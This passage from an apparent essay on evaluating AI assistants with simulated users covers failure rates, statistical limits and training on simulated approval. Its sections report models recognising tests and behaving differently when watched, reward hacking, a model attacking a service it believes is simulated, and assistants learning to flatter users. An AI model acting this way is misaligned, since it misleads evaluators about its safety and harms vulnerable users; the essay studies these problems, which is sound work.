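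Which figure to use depends on how bad the failures are. With a million users, 1% of them vulnerable, A fails 1,000 vulnerable people and 4,950 others, while B fails 400 and 7,920. Choosing B spares 600 vulnerable people but fails 2,970 more of the others. If the failure is excessive praise for a poem, the overall rate is sensible to use, and A is better. If the failure is encouraging someone to stop taking medication, it may well do more than five times as much harm to a vulnerable user as to another user, in which case B is better. The 50% mix would be appropriate for a crisis charity if about half of the people who contact it are vulnerable.

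An evaluator should therefore report the failure rate for each group and state any weights used to combine them. The share of users who are vulnerable may be uncertain. Vulnerable users may also have longer or more frequent conversations than other people, so their share of conversations can differ from their share of users.

Measuring the rates for ordinary users is also much harder. About 280 conversations per assistant would usually be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 4%, but detecting a difference between 0.5% and 0.8% would take about 11,000 per assistant. A test that concentrates on vulnerable users may therefore not establish how the assistants rank overall.

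### When the assistant recognises the test

An assistant may behave differently if it recognises that a user is simulated, and conversations do contain clues. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a simple classifier using 19 features of the conversation distinguished standard simulated airline customers from people with a score of 0.998 out of 1. *TRACER* examined why simulated users seemed non-human. For Gemini and Doubao models, the reasons included a lack of typos, fillers and similar imperfections in 94% to 99% of cases, and giving too much information at once in 78% to 87%.

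It is harder to establish whether assistants use these clues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes models that mention a test unprompted from models that can identify one when asked. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot expressed recognition of the audit, but a chatbot could have recognised it without saying so. Among the 16 models tested with Bloom, only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they were in a test. If recognising a test improves a model's behaviour, those four could rank higher than they should.

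Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed models' reasoning about being in a test. In one experiment, this changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

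Noticing a test could also change a model's behaviour in either direction. Anthropic worries that models behave better when they notice a test, which would make them look safer than they are. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) raises the opposite possibility for cybersecurity tasks, that a model might attack a service because it believes the service is simulated. For most of the models tested there, the reasoning in a majority of runs included the possibility that the service was simulated.

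Anthropic tried two ways of making Petri's conversations more realistic. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten, and researchers added details such as names and places to the seeds. Together, these changes reduced stated awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions afterwards, but this may not mean they behaved better. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models overlooked them.

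Some clues that an assistant is being tested come from the scenario rather than the simulated user. An assistant that suddenly has access to a company's secrets and a reason to leak them may suspect a test, even if the user sounds natural.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of its transcripts that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results on reward hacking, though most of the transcripts still didn't pass for real use.

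### Finding one failure and finding none

There is a strong ethical case for simulation because it would be unethical to recruit suicidal people to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse. Even Bean and colleagues, who studied ordinary illnesses, used invented cases to limit the risk to participants. The alternatives to simulation are to replay conversations in which people have already come to harm, to have actors or clinicians play the user, or to wait for complaints.

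As with the booking system, a single failure is informative however often it occurs, provided that a real person could plausibly have sent the same messages. If a simulated user says they have stopped sleeping and no longer need their medication, and the assistant congratulates them, the developer can look for the cause, fix it and test the same situation again.

Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. After $n$ independent conversations without one, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

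$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works when $n$ is large. After 300 clean conversations, the true failure rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each profile only three times with each chatbot. If all three runs are clean, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate for that profile and chatbot, although the results for similar profiles provide further evidence.

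More runs reduce this uncertainty only for conversations with the same simulated user. A thousand conversations between GPT-5 and the peppy model could still have revealed few problems. Using several models as the user, with different personas and some much longer conversations, would make a finding of few problems more convincing, but it still wouldn't cover things real users do that none of the simulated users did.

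### Training on simulated approval

Training an assistant on simulated users' ratings can teach it to agree with users' mistakes. Suppose the simulated user is mistaken in 20% of conversations, and in those it approves of 90% of replies that agree with it and 50% of replies that correct it. An assistant that always agrees will then have an overall approval rate 8 points higher than one that always corrects the mistake, because $0.20 \times (90 - 50) = 8$. The training algorithm receives only the approval, so it reinforces agreement. If the developer then tests the assistant with the same simulated user, the test will show an 8-point improvement.

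Training on human approval can have the same effect, since people also like agreement and can be satisfied with an agent that has failed their task. Simulation adds to the problem because the assistant can be trained on one simulated user's habits for millions of conversations. Also, a person who follows bad advice may come back and complain, but a simulated user never experiences the consequences, and its rating usually depends only on what the assistant said.

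A simulated user that checks facts, as Luna does, would penalise agreement with mistakes it can detect. Agreement would still be rewarded where the simulated user lacks the correct answer, and the assistant could learn to flatter it in just those cases. Using the same model as the user or judge in testing would probably not reveal this. Where a program can check facts, rewarding correct ones removes much of the incentive to flatter. For other answers, the developer needs ratings from people or experts who had no part in the training.

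Training with simulated users can still produce real improvements. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an agent trained in simulation to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview. In a randomised, double-blind test with psychiatrists playing the patients, the trained agent outperformed the original model on examination skills, communication, diagnosis and initial treatment plans. Training also reduced unsafe behaviour with deliberately difficult patients but didn't eliminate it. In the remaining failures, the agent mainly underestimated how urgent a case was or missed warning signs. Some failures were omissions, such as not asking the question that would have uncovered a hidden crisis. An agent has little chance to learn to ask such questions if its simulated patients mention suicidal thoughts unprompted, and the omission won't lower an approval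 score if the patient leaves satisfied.
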